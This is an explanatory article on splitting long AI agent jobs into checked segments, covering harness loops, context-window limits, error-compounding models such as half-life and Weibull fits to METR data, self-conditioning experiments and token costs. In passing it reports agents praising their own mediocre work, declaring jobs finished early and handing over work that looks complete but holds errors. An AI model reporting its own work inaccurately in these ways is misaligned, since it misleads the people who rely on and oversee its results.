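# Short agent steps versus long agent sessions: containing failures, context limits and timeouts

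## What an agent session is and where it can be divided

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A large job can take hundreds of rounds. OpenAI's engineers regularly see Codex, the company's coding agent, work on a single task for more than six hours, according to *Long-Running AI Agent Runtime in 2026* (2026), a practitioner's guide to the software that keeps such runs going.

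A job of that size can run as one long session or as a chain of short segments. In a long session, every action builds on the record of all earlier ones. In a chain, each segment starts with a fresh record, does a bounded piece of work and hands over a written result once it has passed a check. The choice affects how far a mistake can spread and how much work a crash destroys.

An agent might have to convert forty modules of a program, each roughly one source file, from an old library to a new one, run the tests and submit the change for review. Companies already give agents work like this. In 2024 Airbnb used language models to move its test files to a different testing library, and its *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes a pipeline of separate steps for each file, with automatic retries.

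### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the tools, stores the state of the work and decides when to stop or retry. Cloudflare's developer documentation page *Harnesses* describes it as the loop that turns a single model call into an agent. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) formally defines it by four functions: it mediates between the model's output and outside action, maintains state from one model call to the next, constrains which actions the model may take, and keeps memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model.

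*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's cycle, and the forty-module job would start the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. It sends this to the model as tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. The model returns either a final message or a tool request. For this job, it requests a list of the program's files. The harness runs the command and appends both the request and the listing to the prompt.

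The second call therefore contains everything in the first, plus the listing, and the model returns a request to read the new library's migration guide. On the third call it opens module 1, and on the fourth it edits the file. On the fifth it runs the module's tests, and two of them fail because, say, the new library returns times in UTC where the old one returned local time. The test output also goes into the prompt, and the sixth call produces a corrected edit.

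A step is one model call and the action it triggers. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, even if that message contains an incorrect report that all forty modules now work.

The prompt grows at every step and can reach the limit of the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. Bolin points out that the model's output counts towards this limit as well as the input. A session is a continuous run in which each step builds on the history accumulated in the prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" to mean the stored log of everything that happened, which can stay complete even after the harness has removed parts of it from the model's input.

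### Where a cut can go

Codex sends every request complete, so the server needs no record of previous ones. The harness maintains the continuity of a session by putting the old history before the newest result each time. A harness can therefore cut a session between any two steps by starting the next input from something shorter than the full history.

Most points in a session are bad places to cut. A cut between the failed test and the corrected edit would leave module 1 half converted and lose the test output showing what went wrong. A cut after module 4 has passed its tests is much safer, because the work so far is saved in files and can be tested. A segment is the work between two cuts like this. It has one or more steps, a fresh context, and a defined output that can be checked.

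When the forty-module job runs as a single session, the instructions and the original code go in at the start, and a submitted change comes out several hundred steps later. The discovery about UTC enters the history at step 5 and is still there, word for word, when the agent reaches module 31, unless the harness has had to shorten the history by then.

Run as ten segments of four modules each, the same job looks like this:

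| Segment | What enters | What leaves once the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (modules 1–4) | Instructions, migration guide, original code | Four converted modules, test results, a first handover note |
| 2 to 9 (modules 5–36, four at a time) | Instructions, migration guide, the code as accepted so far, the latest handover note | Four more converted modules, test results, a revised handover note |
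| 10 (modules 37–40) | The same as for segments 2 to 9 | The last four modules, results of the full test suite, the change submitted for review |

The handover note is a written record, kept outside the model's context, from which the next segment continues. If segment 6 fails its check, the harness can discard modules 21 to 24 and rerun the segment from the code and note that segment 5 left. But the UTC discovery now reaches module 31 only if segment 1 wrote it into the note and the later segments kept it there.

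Someone also has to decide where the boundaries go. Liu distinguishes workflows, in which the developer's code fixes the sequence of steps, from harness-style systems, in which the model chooses its own. The chain in the table combines the two, since the order of segments is fixed but the model chooses its steps within each one. Liu finds that many production systems are built this way. The groups don't have to follow the module numbering. Anthropic's 2026 guide to large code migrations recommends first mapping the dependencies between files, then using the map to decide which files to convert early and which to batch together. If module 6 relies on a function in module 38, putting them in segments 2 and 10 is likely to cause problems.

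### Four measures of length

"Long" can refer to the number of steps, the number of tokens, the elapsed time or the time the task would take a skilled person, and people often confuse these. In *Long-running Agents* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani complains of a related confusion over "long-running", which can mean many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, or an agent whose identity persists across tasks.

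Clock time is the least informative measure of how much an agent has done. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders spare parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, may wait two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works only in short bursts between the waits. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* estimates that a model's reply takes seconds to minutes, a tool takes seconds to hours, and a person's approval takes hours to days. A three-week run may contain only a few dozen steps, which fit easily into one context window. Such a run could easily be interrupted by a server restart, but its history is unlikely to grow long enough for the model to lose track of its instructions.

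Token use also doesn't always change in proportion to the number of steps. *Long-Running AI Agent Runtime in 2026* reports a test by the software company Vercel, which had replaced most of one agent's tools with a single tool for running commands. The old version's worst case took 724 seconds, 100 steps and 145,463 tokens, and failed. The new version's worst case took 141 seconds, 19 steps and 67,483 tokens, and succeeded. Steps fell by a factor of about five and tokens by a factor of about two, so the average step in the new version used more than twice as many tokens.

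Token counts need some care, because the harness sends the history again at every step. Say the fixed instructions take *c* tokens and each step adds *d* more. The prompt at step *k* is then *c* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens long, and *n* steps together send

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. To put invented but plausible numbers on the forty-module job, let the instructions take 10,000 tokens, let each step add 1,000, and allow ten steps per module, or 400 in all. As a single session, the job ends with a prompt of 409,000 tokens and sends about 84 million along the way. That would fit a context window of a million tokens, but would overrun one of 200,000 before the agent was halfway through. Each of ten segments of 40 steps ends with a prompt of 49,000 tokens, and all ten together send about 12 million.

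This somewhat overstates the advantage of segments because it assumes that a new segment needs no extra steps to establish the state of the task. It also treats all tokens as equally expensive, but a provider can reuse its earlier computation for any part of a prompt that has not changed since the previous call. Bolin notes that with this caching, the work of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation. Liu cites figures from the agent company Manus that put the price of a cached input token at about a tenth of the price of an uncached one.

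Human working time is a property of the task, so it stays the same however the agent does the work. Researchers use it to compare models by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. Human working time can differ greatly from the other measures. Anthropic's migration guide describes how an engineer used agents to translate the 1,448 files of Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, from one programming language to another. According to the guide, migrations of that size used to take several years, and this one took less than two weeks. It used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, at a list price of about $165,000. The work was not done in a single session. A script divided the files into batches and counted a file as done once its translation existed on disk, so the work could stop and resume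 at any point.

### Three sources of failure

*Long-Running AI Agent Runtime in 2026* describes a recognisable set of problems that begin to appear once a run passes about thirty minutes of wall-clock time, most of which have little to do with how well the model reasons. The guide sorts them by symptom into poor output, runaway cost, lost state and crashes, and trouble with the context window. Sorting them by cause is more useful for deciding how to divide the work.

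The model can make a wrong decision even when it has all the relevant information. In the forty-module job, it might convert module 7 with the wrong time zone although the UTC discovery is in its prompt, or declare the job finished at module 36. Having the model judge its own work doesn't reliably help. Anthropic reported in 2026, after building applications with long-running agents, that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre.

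Information can also go missing from the context. Codex, for example, replaces its history with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold, which is called compaction. If the user asked at the start to keep the names of public functions unchanged, and the shorter version omits this, the model may rename one in module 25 for reasons that look sensible given what it can still read. The same instruction can also be missing from a handover note.

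The software around the model can also go wrong. Processes restart, calls to outside services fail, and messages arrive late, twice or never. An agent might submit the finished change and crash before recording that it did so, and a restart that doesn't check for this would submit the change again. Prakash writes about durable execution, which records finished steps so that a restarted program skips them.

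These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container (the isolated environment in which the agent ran) all looked the same to the engineers. The causes can also combine. Some models start wrapping up their work early, as if they were nearing the end of their context window, sometimes with plenty of room left. In that case, the state of the context causes a bad decision even though no information has been lost.

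*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, when it becomes active.

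Suppose the harness keeps only the first 200 lines of any test output. This fault lies dormant through the first six modules, whose tests print fewer than 200 lines. Module 7 prints 260 lines, and the one failing test is on line 240. The history now shows module 7 as passing, which is an error. The agent works through another 33 modules with nothing visibly wrong, and the failure occurs only when it submits a change that breaks the program.

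Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure. Someone might have rerun the tests for module 7 first, or the agent might have rewritten the module for some other reason. How much a cut helps depends largely on what happens between the error and the failure. In their scheme each component of a system is itself a system, so a segment can fail even if the whole job doesn't. If segment 2 delivers a broken module 7, the segment has failed, but for the job as a whole the broken module is still only an error. A check at the boundary could catch it before segment 3 builds on it, provided the check reads past line 200.

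### The case for each design

Short segments let someone inspect each piece of work and redo it if necessary. A reviewer can reasonably read through four modules, and rejecting them discards only four modules' worth of work. Starting fresh also clears failed attempts from the agent's context. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, advises users who have corrected the agent more than twice on the same issue to clear the history and start over with a better prompt. It says this almost always works better than a long session full of corrections. For large migrations, it suggests having the agent list the files, running a separate call for each, and refining the prompt on the first two or three before starting on the rest.

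A long session keeps everything the agent has learned, including things that nobody would have thought to write down. For example, the agent might notice at module 3 that one test fails at random, which seems unimportant until the same thing happens at module 29. Every handover requires deciding what to keep, and *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is difficult to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. Starting fresh also adds coordination, tokens and delay, according to Anthropic's account of long-running application building. Its author had relied on fresh starts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not, so the author dropped the fresh starts and ran the whole build as one continuous session, using compaction to keep the history within the context window.

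## How errors build up over a long run

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability *p*. Suppose also that the outcome of one step has no effect on the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Two steps in a row then both go right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps all go right with probability *p*ⁿ. To find how long a run can get before its chance of success falls to some level *s*, set *p*ⁿ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

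*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula and call *n* the horizon length. With a per-step reliability of 0.99, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. With 0.999, the length rises to about 693 steps. If the job requires an 80% chance of success, the lengths fall to about 22 and 223 steps.

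When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible run ten times as long. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of short questions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short benchmarks while the length of the tasks models can finish grows exponentially.

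The forty-module job took 400 steps in the earlier estimate. At a per-step reliability of 0.99, the agent would complete them all correctly about 2% of the time, and at 0.999, about 67% of the time. To reach 90%, it could make only about one mistake in 3,800 steps.

Splitting a job into segments doesn't by itself change the chance that the whole job succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a 40-step segment succeeds with probability *p*⁴⁰, and ten such segments all succeed with probability *p*⁴⁰⁰, the same as one 400-step run. Splitting helps if a check between segments catches a mistake and triggers a retry, or if the fresh context makes individual steps more reliable. How much it helps therefore depends on how far real agents depart from the assumptions behind *p*ⁿ.

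### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to realistic tasks, using time instead of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated each model's time horizon. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has come. Minutes here measure how long a skilled person would need, and the model gives the same result whether an hour-long task is divided into six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces.

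If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's chance of success declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

This predicts that the 80% time horizon will be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it, and that the 99% horizon will be about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. He also judged that the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one free parameter instead of two.

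METR has since added more tasks and tested many more models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both horizons for each model. The last column below shows what the 80% horizon would be if the hazard rate were constant.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 0.15 | 1 h 9 min |
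| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3 h 57 min | 43 min | 0.18 | 1 h 16 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 0.13 | 1 h 43 min |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 0.14 | 2 h 7 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 0.12 | 2 h 6 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.26 | 1 h 53 min |
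| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 0.16 | 1 h 50 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 9 min |

All nine ratios are below 0.32, though they should fall on both sides of it if the half-life model were right and the estimates merely noisy. They aren't nine independent tests, however, because METR used the same tasks and fitting method for every model. Any single ratio is also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to test this way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities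 relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how they are calculated. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and the steepness of the curve fixes the ratio between the two horizons. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and even a few such failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this with Opus 4.6 data changed so that the model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record has improved, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

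Errors in the estimated task lengths also widen the gap. METR adjusted for these errors using several different curves, on both the full set of tasks and the private tasks alone. The adjustments raised Opus 4.6's ratio from 0.10 to between 0.17 and 0.23, which is still well below 0.32.

OpenAI's figures allow a test of the half-life model that doesn't rely on METR's curve. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The second group takes twice as long, so a constant hazard rate would give a success rate of 0.46² = 21%. In March the agents had completed 23% and 13%, and the same calculation gives 5% for the longer tasks. In both months, success on the longer tasks was much higher than the half-life model predicts.

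Success on short tasks is correspondingly worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. If the hazard rate were constant and matched the 46% figure, that length would be around 50 minutes.

### A falling hazard rate or a mix of tasks

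Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change. Engineers often use it, under the name of the Weibull distribution, to describe how machine parts fail. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the overall time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as in a part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so that whatever has survived for a while is likely to go on surviving.

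Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the same tasks. Ord accepted this result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He reads the models as clustering around 0.6. At that value, the Weibull formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the table above. Applied to OpenAI's figures, the formula predicts 31% success on the longer tasks in October and 11% in March, compared with the 35% and 13% that the agents achieved.

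The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve does. Hamilton found that each curve fit seven models better, with METR's slightly better overall. The curves diverge only at the extremes, where there is little data. Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's, and concludes that nobody really knows how long it is.

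A κ below 1 can result from differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. For example, a model might always solve the same 80% of 15-minute tasks and the same 50% of two-hour tasks, and never solve the others. Its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes and its 50% horizon two hours, a ratio of 0.125. This model would make no random errors, so the ratio would depend only on how the share of tasks beyond its ability grows with length.

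METR's results for GPT-5 are partly like this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

Ord pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that the hazard rate can be constant on each task and still fall across a group of tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other, harder half. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 97 minutes, and the ratio of those times is 0.21. Most of the failures on short tasks come from the harder half. By two hours, the agent has nearly always failed on those tasks, and its remaining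 successes come from the easier half, where the hazard rate is low.

The best way to divide work depends on which explanation is right. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, an essay that builds on Ord's and Hamilton's analyses, treats the falling hazard rate as a property of the agent. It concludes that splitting a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting a single agent retry, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. This doesn't follow if the fall comes from a mix of tasks. Starting with a fresh context then doesn't make an agent more likely to fail at converting module 21, because the result depends on whether the agent can convert that module, not on where the module comes in the sequence.

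METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail on the whole task, so its curves compare short tasks with long ones but don't show when in a run the agent went wrong. Finding that out requires experiments that score every step.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or prior knowledge. They gave a model a list that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they supplied one of the words, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

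In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. The models could easily look up numbers when they had nothing else to do, and could easily add two numbers, but they had trouble keeping the total up to date over many turns.

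The researchers also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not lower later scores. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the run went on, so *p* was not constant.

With every turn, the record in the model's context gets longer and contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record. In one version they made every earlier answer correct, so any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the context. In others they replaced a chosen share of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning.

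Length alone affected larger models less. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no wrong answers, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because much of a language model's training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, that may be another wrong answer.

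Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, were largely unaffected. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same result. The finding therefore rests on one family of models, one artificial task and runs of 100 turns.

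Self-conditioning is probably weaker in current agents, since most use reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures in answering research questions resembled self-conditioning, as did 48% in household tasks in a text simulation and 33% in online shopping, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed.

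An agent can also repeat its mistakes through the files it edits. Suppose it writes a faulty time conversion into module 7 and later uses that file as a pattern for module 12. The error can spread this way even if the model ignores its earlier messages or starts with a fresh context, because the faulty file is still there.

In a separate test, the study's researchers measured how many values a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add no more than six. These scores are now out of date because companies have replaced all of these models with much stronger ones.

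Two attempted remedies are more relevant to agent design. In the first, the researchers told the models to recheck their total on every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited because they often made mistakes in the recalculation itself. In the second, the researchers showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. It then kept going considerably longer, and a smaller window worked better than a larger one. This task requires only the latest total, though, so the discarded history contained nothing the model still needed.

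### Step count and context length

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), cutting the context had the opposite effect. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four artificial tasks whose answers a program could check exactly. In three of them, the model received a sequence of operations and had to track account balances, follow one variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, called ToolQA, the model had to follow a hidden chain of nodes to its end, and it could find each next node only by inspecting the current one with a tool.

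For the first three tasks, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways. In the natural version, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the full history. In the compressed version, it also received one instruction per turn, but saw only a carried-over state and the recent history. In the padded version, it received all the instructions in a single turn.

Models did best in the natural version at every length from 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about a third in the natural version and by half in the compressed one. The padded version started lower and declined at about the same rate as the natural one. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, and that trimming the history to save money is likely to backfire.

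For these tasks that seems right, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with Gemma3-12B. Cutting the history removes both old mistakes and information, and the effect depends on which mattered more. A running total is easy to carry forward in full, but there are more chances to lose something with a set of balances or a variable hidden among distractions. The forty-module job is closer to Mittal's case, since no single number can capture what the agent knows after module 20.

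Mittal also reports that accuracy fell within the long runs, from an average of 58% of steps correct in the first third to 44% in the last third. The first mistake tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents seldom recovered from it. Mittal reads this as a rising hazard rate, but the paper doesn't define per-step accuracy precisely. If a step counts as wrong whenever the balance it produces is wrong, one early mistake makes every later step count as wrong too, and accuracy would fall through the run even at a constant hazard rate. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each turn against the model's own previous total.

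The results for ToolQA are easier to interpret, because they record only whether the agent reached the end of the chain.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

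Mittal found that a geometric curve, the *p*ⁿ law, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but on ToolQA these five models' scores fell faster than that curve predicts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.87 at 8 steps. If its per-step success rate *p* were constant, it would have scored 0.87² = 0.76 at 16 steps, but it scored 0.13. Its record was perfect on chains of up to four steps, so tests limited to that length would not have revealed the decline.

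These results have considerable limits. The tasks are synthetic, and most of the models are old. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and none of the nine models is close to the strongest of late 2026. The ToolQA scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per entry. Two successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 4% to 38%.

One of Mittal's main results doesn't follow from the stated calculation. Mittal takes an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. No single per-step reliability gives both figures, since 0.42 at 8 steps requires 0.90 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires 0.986.

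Mittal most likely computed *p*ⁿ separately for each combination of model and task, then averaged the results. Combinations with a reliability close to 1 would keep the average up long after the others had dropped to zero, for the same reason that a mix of tasks bends METR's curves. On that reading, 0.24 means that roughly a quarter of the combinations were nearly perfect, and it would be misleading as an estimate of a typical agent's chance of finishing a 100-step job.

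The kinds of mistakes agents make can also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models in more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, then used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. The model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 40 runs.

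As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors made up more of the failures, including cases in which the agent forgot a constraint from the original instructions. A short test would show few of these errors. Converting a single module takes only ten steps, which gives the agent hardly any time to forget the instructions, so per-step reliability measured on one module would probably be too optimistic for all forty.

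### When agents repair their mistakes

The *p*ⁿ law assumes that any mistake makes the whole run fail. In the forty-module job, the agent's first version of module 1 failed two tests, and its next edit fixed the problem. Under the law, that run would still count as having failed at step 4.

Repairing mistakes can make an agent much more likely to complete a long run. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them before they do any harm, the effective error rate is 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 400 steps rises from 2% to 67%. This estimate ignores the extra steps that repairs take and any new mistakes they introduce.

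Some mistakes stay in the work for a while before the agent finds them. Say each step spoils correct work with probability *e*, and each step repairs spoiled work with probability *q*. As the run goes on, the chance that the work is in a correct state settles at

*q* / (*q* + *e*)

With *e* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.2, that is 95%, whether the run has 400 steps or 4,000. Under *p*ⁿ, it would approach zero as the run got longer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, drew the pessimistic conclusion in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues note that their formula rests on similar assumptions and present it only as a simplified guide.

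In practice, *q* varies widely. It is high when a test fails immediately and the output points to the faulty line. It is close to zero when the harness cuts off the test output before the failure, as in the earlier example of module 7. It also tends to fall as other work builds on the mistake, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The artificial tasks gave the models little help in correcting mistakes. The running-sum task gives no sign that a total is wrong, so its results apply more to unchecked execution than to an agent that can run tests.

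People may recover from errors better than agents do. In METR's original data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A half-life of 1.5 hours would give 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which appears to be a slip). Hamilton interprets the low κ for humans as a sign of better error correction, but Ord pointed out that combining results from people of different ability could also explain this.

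The success rates that OpenAI reports for current models already reflect any mistakes the agents fixed along the way. If a task of four to eight hours took 400 steps, a success rate of 35% would correspond to an effective reliability of about 0.997 per step, but that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the agents made and fixed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that assignments that look finished can still contain errors that take people substantial work to correct. In those cases the agent had stopped looking for mistakes, so more time in the same session would not have helped unless something prompted it to look again.

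## What happens as the context window fills

A growing prompt can cause problems even if the agent makes no mistakes. The context window sets a hard limit on the prompt's length, but models often start to use the prompt's contents less accurately well before that. This soft limit depends on the model and the task.

### The hard limit

The context window has to hold the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request, whatever history the harness has kept, and the model's reply, including any reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The remaining 128,000 tokens are the most the model can write in one reply.

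Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a context window and a maximum output of 1 million tokens each. Windows can also vary between a company's products. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 1 million tokens for chats with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, 500,000 for Opus 4.8, and 200,000 for models it doesn't list.

If the input is too long, the provider's server normally rejects the request, and the agent can't take another step until the harness shortens the prompt. If the input fits but leaves too little room for the reply, the reply breaks off, possibly halfway through an edit to a file. Harnesses therefore tend to shorten the prompt before the window is full. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents with a harness that begins compressing unused files when the window is 40% full and summarises older turns at 60%.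 At 95% it keeps only the last two turns and the current state of the project, so an instruction from the start of the session could easily be lost.

A cruder method is to drop the oldest text and keep whatever fits. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) did this in *LOCA-bench*, which tested agents on office tasks. Among the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest windows and called tools most often. Zeng and colleagues attribute this largely to the agents fetching information again after the harness had cut it. In one set of tasks, Opus 4.5 used 433,000 tokens per run with a 200,000-token window, while GPT-5.2 used 141,000 with a window twice as large and succeeded slightly more often.

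### What a long history costs

The earlier estimate for the forty-module job assumed that each step adds 1,000 tokens. An agent that reads whole source files and full test logs could easily add 5,000. If the fixed instructions also take 5,000 tokens, the prompt reaches 1 million tokens at step 200, and the 200 prompts total about 100 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra could not reach step 200, because the 185th prompt would exceed its input limit.

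The same 200 steps could run as ten fresh segments of 20 steps, each starting with the instructions and a 10,000-token handover note. The longest prompt would then be 110,000 tokens, and the total would be

10 × (20 × 15,000 + 5,000 × 20 × 19 / 2) = 12.5 million

or about an eighth as much.

With at least some providers, caching makes the difference in price much smaller than the difference in tokens. In a single session, the harness writes each token to the cache once and reads it again at every later step. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens for ordinary input, $12.50 for cache writes and $0.25 for cache reads. OpenAI charges the same for ordinary input and cache writes, but $1 per million for cache reads, and doubles all these prices for prompts over 272,000 tokens.

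| | One 200-step session | Ten 20-step segments |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens processed | 100.5 million | 12.5 million |
| Fable 5.1, no caching | $1,005 | $125 |
| Fable 5.1, with caching | $37 | $17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with caching | over $200 | $25 |

These figures leave out output, which would cost about the same either way, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra's long session includes the last 16 steps, which would not fit in the context window. With caching, splitting the job saves about $20 on one model and nearly $200 on the other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists ordinary input at $8 and cache reads at $0.20, both a fifth lower than before, so the comparison is much the same for the newer model.

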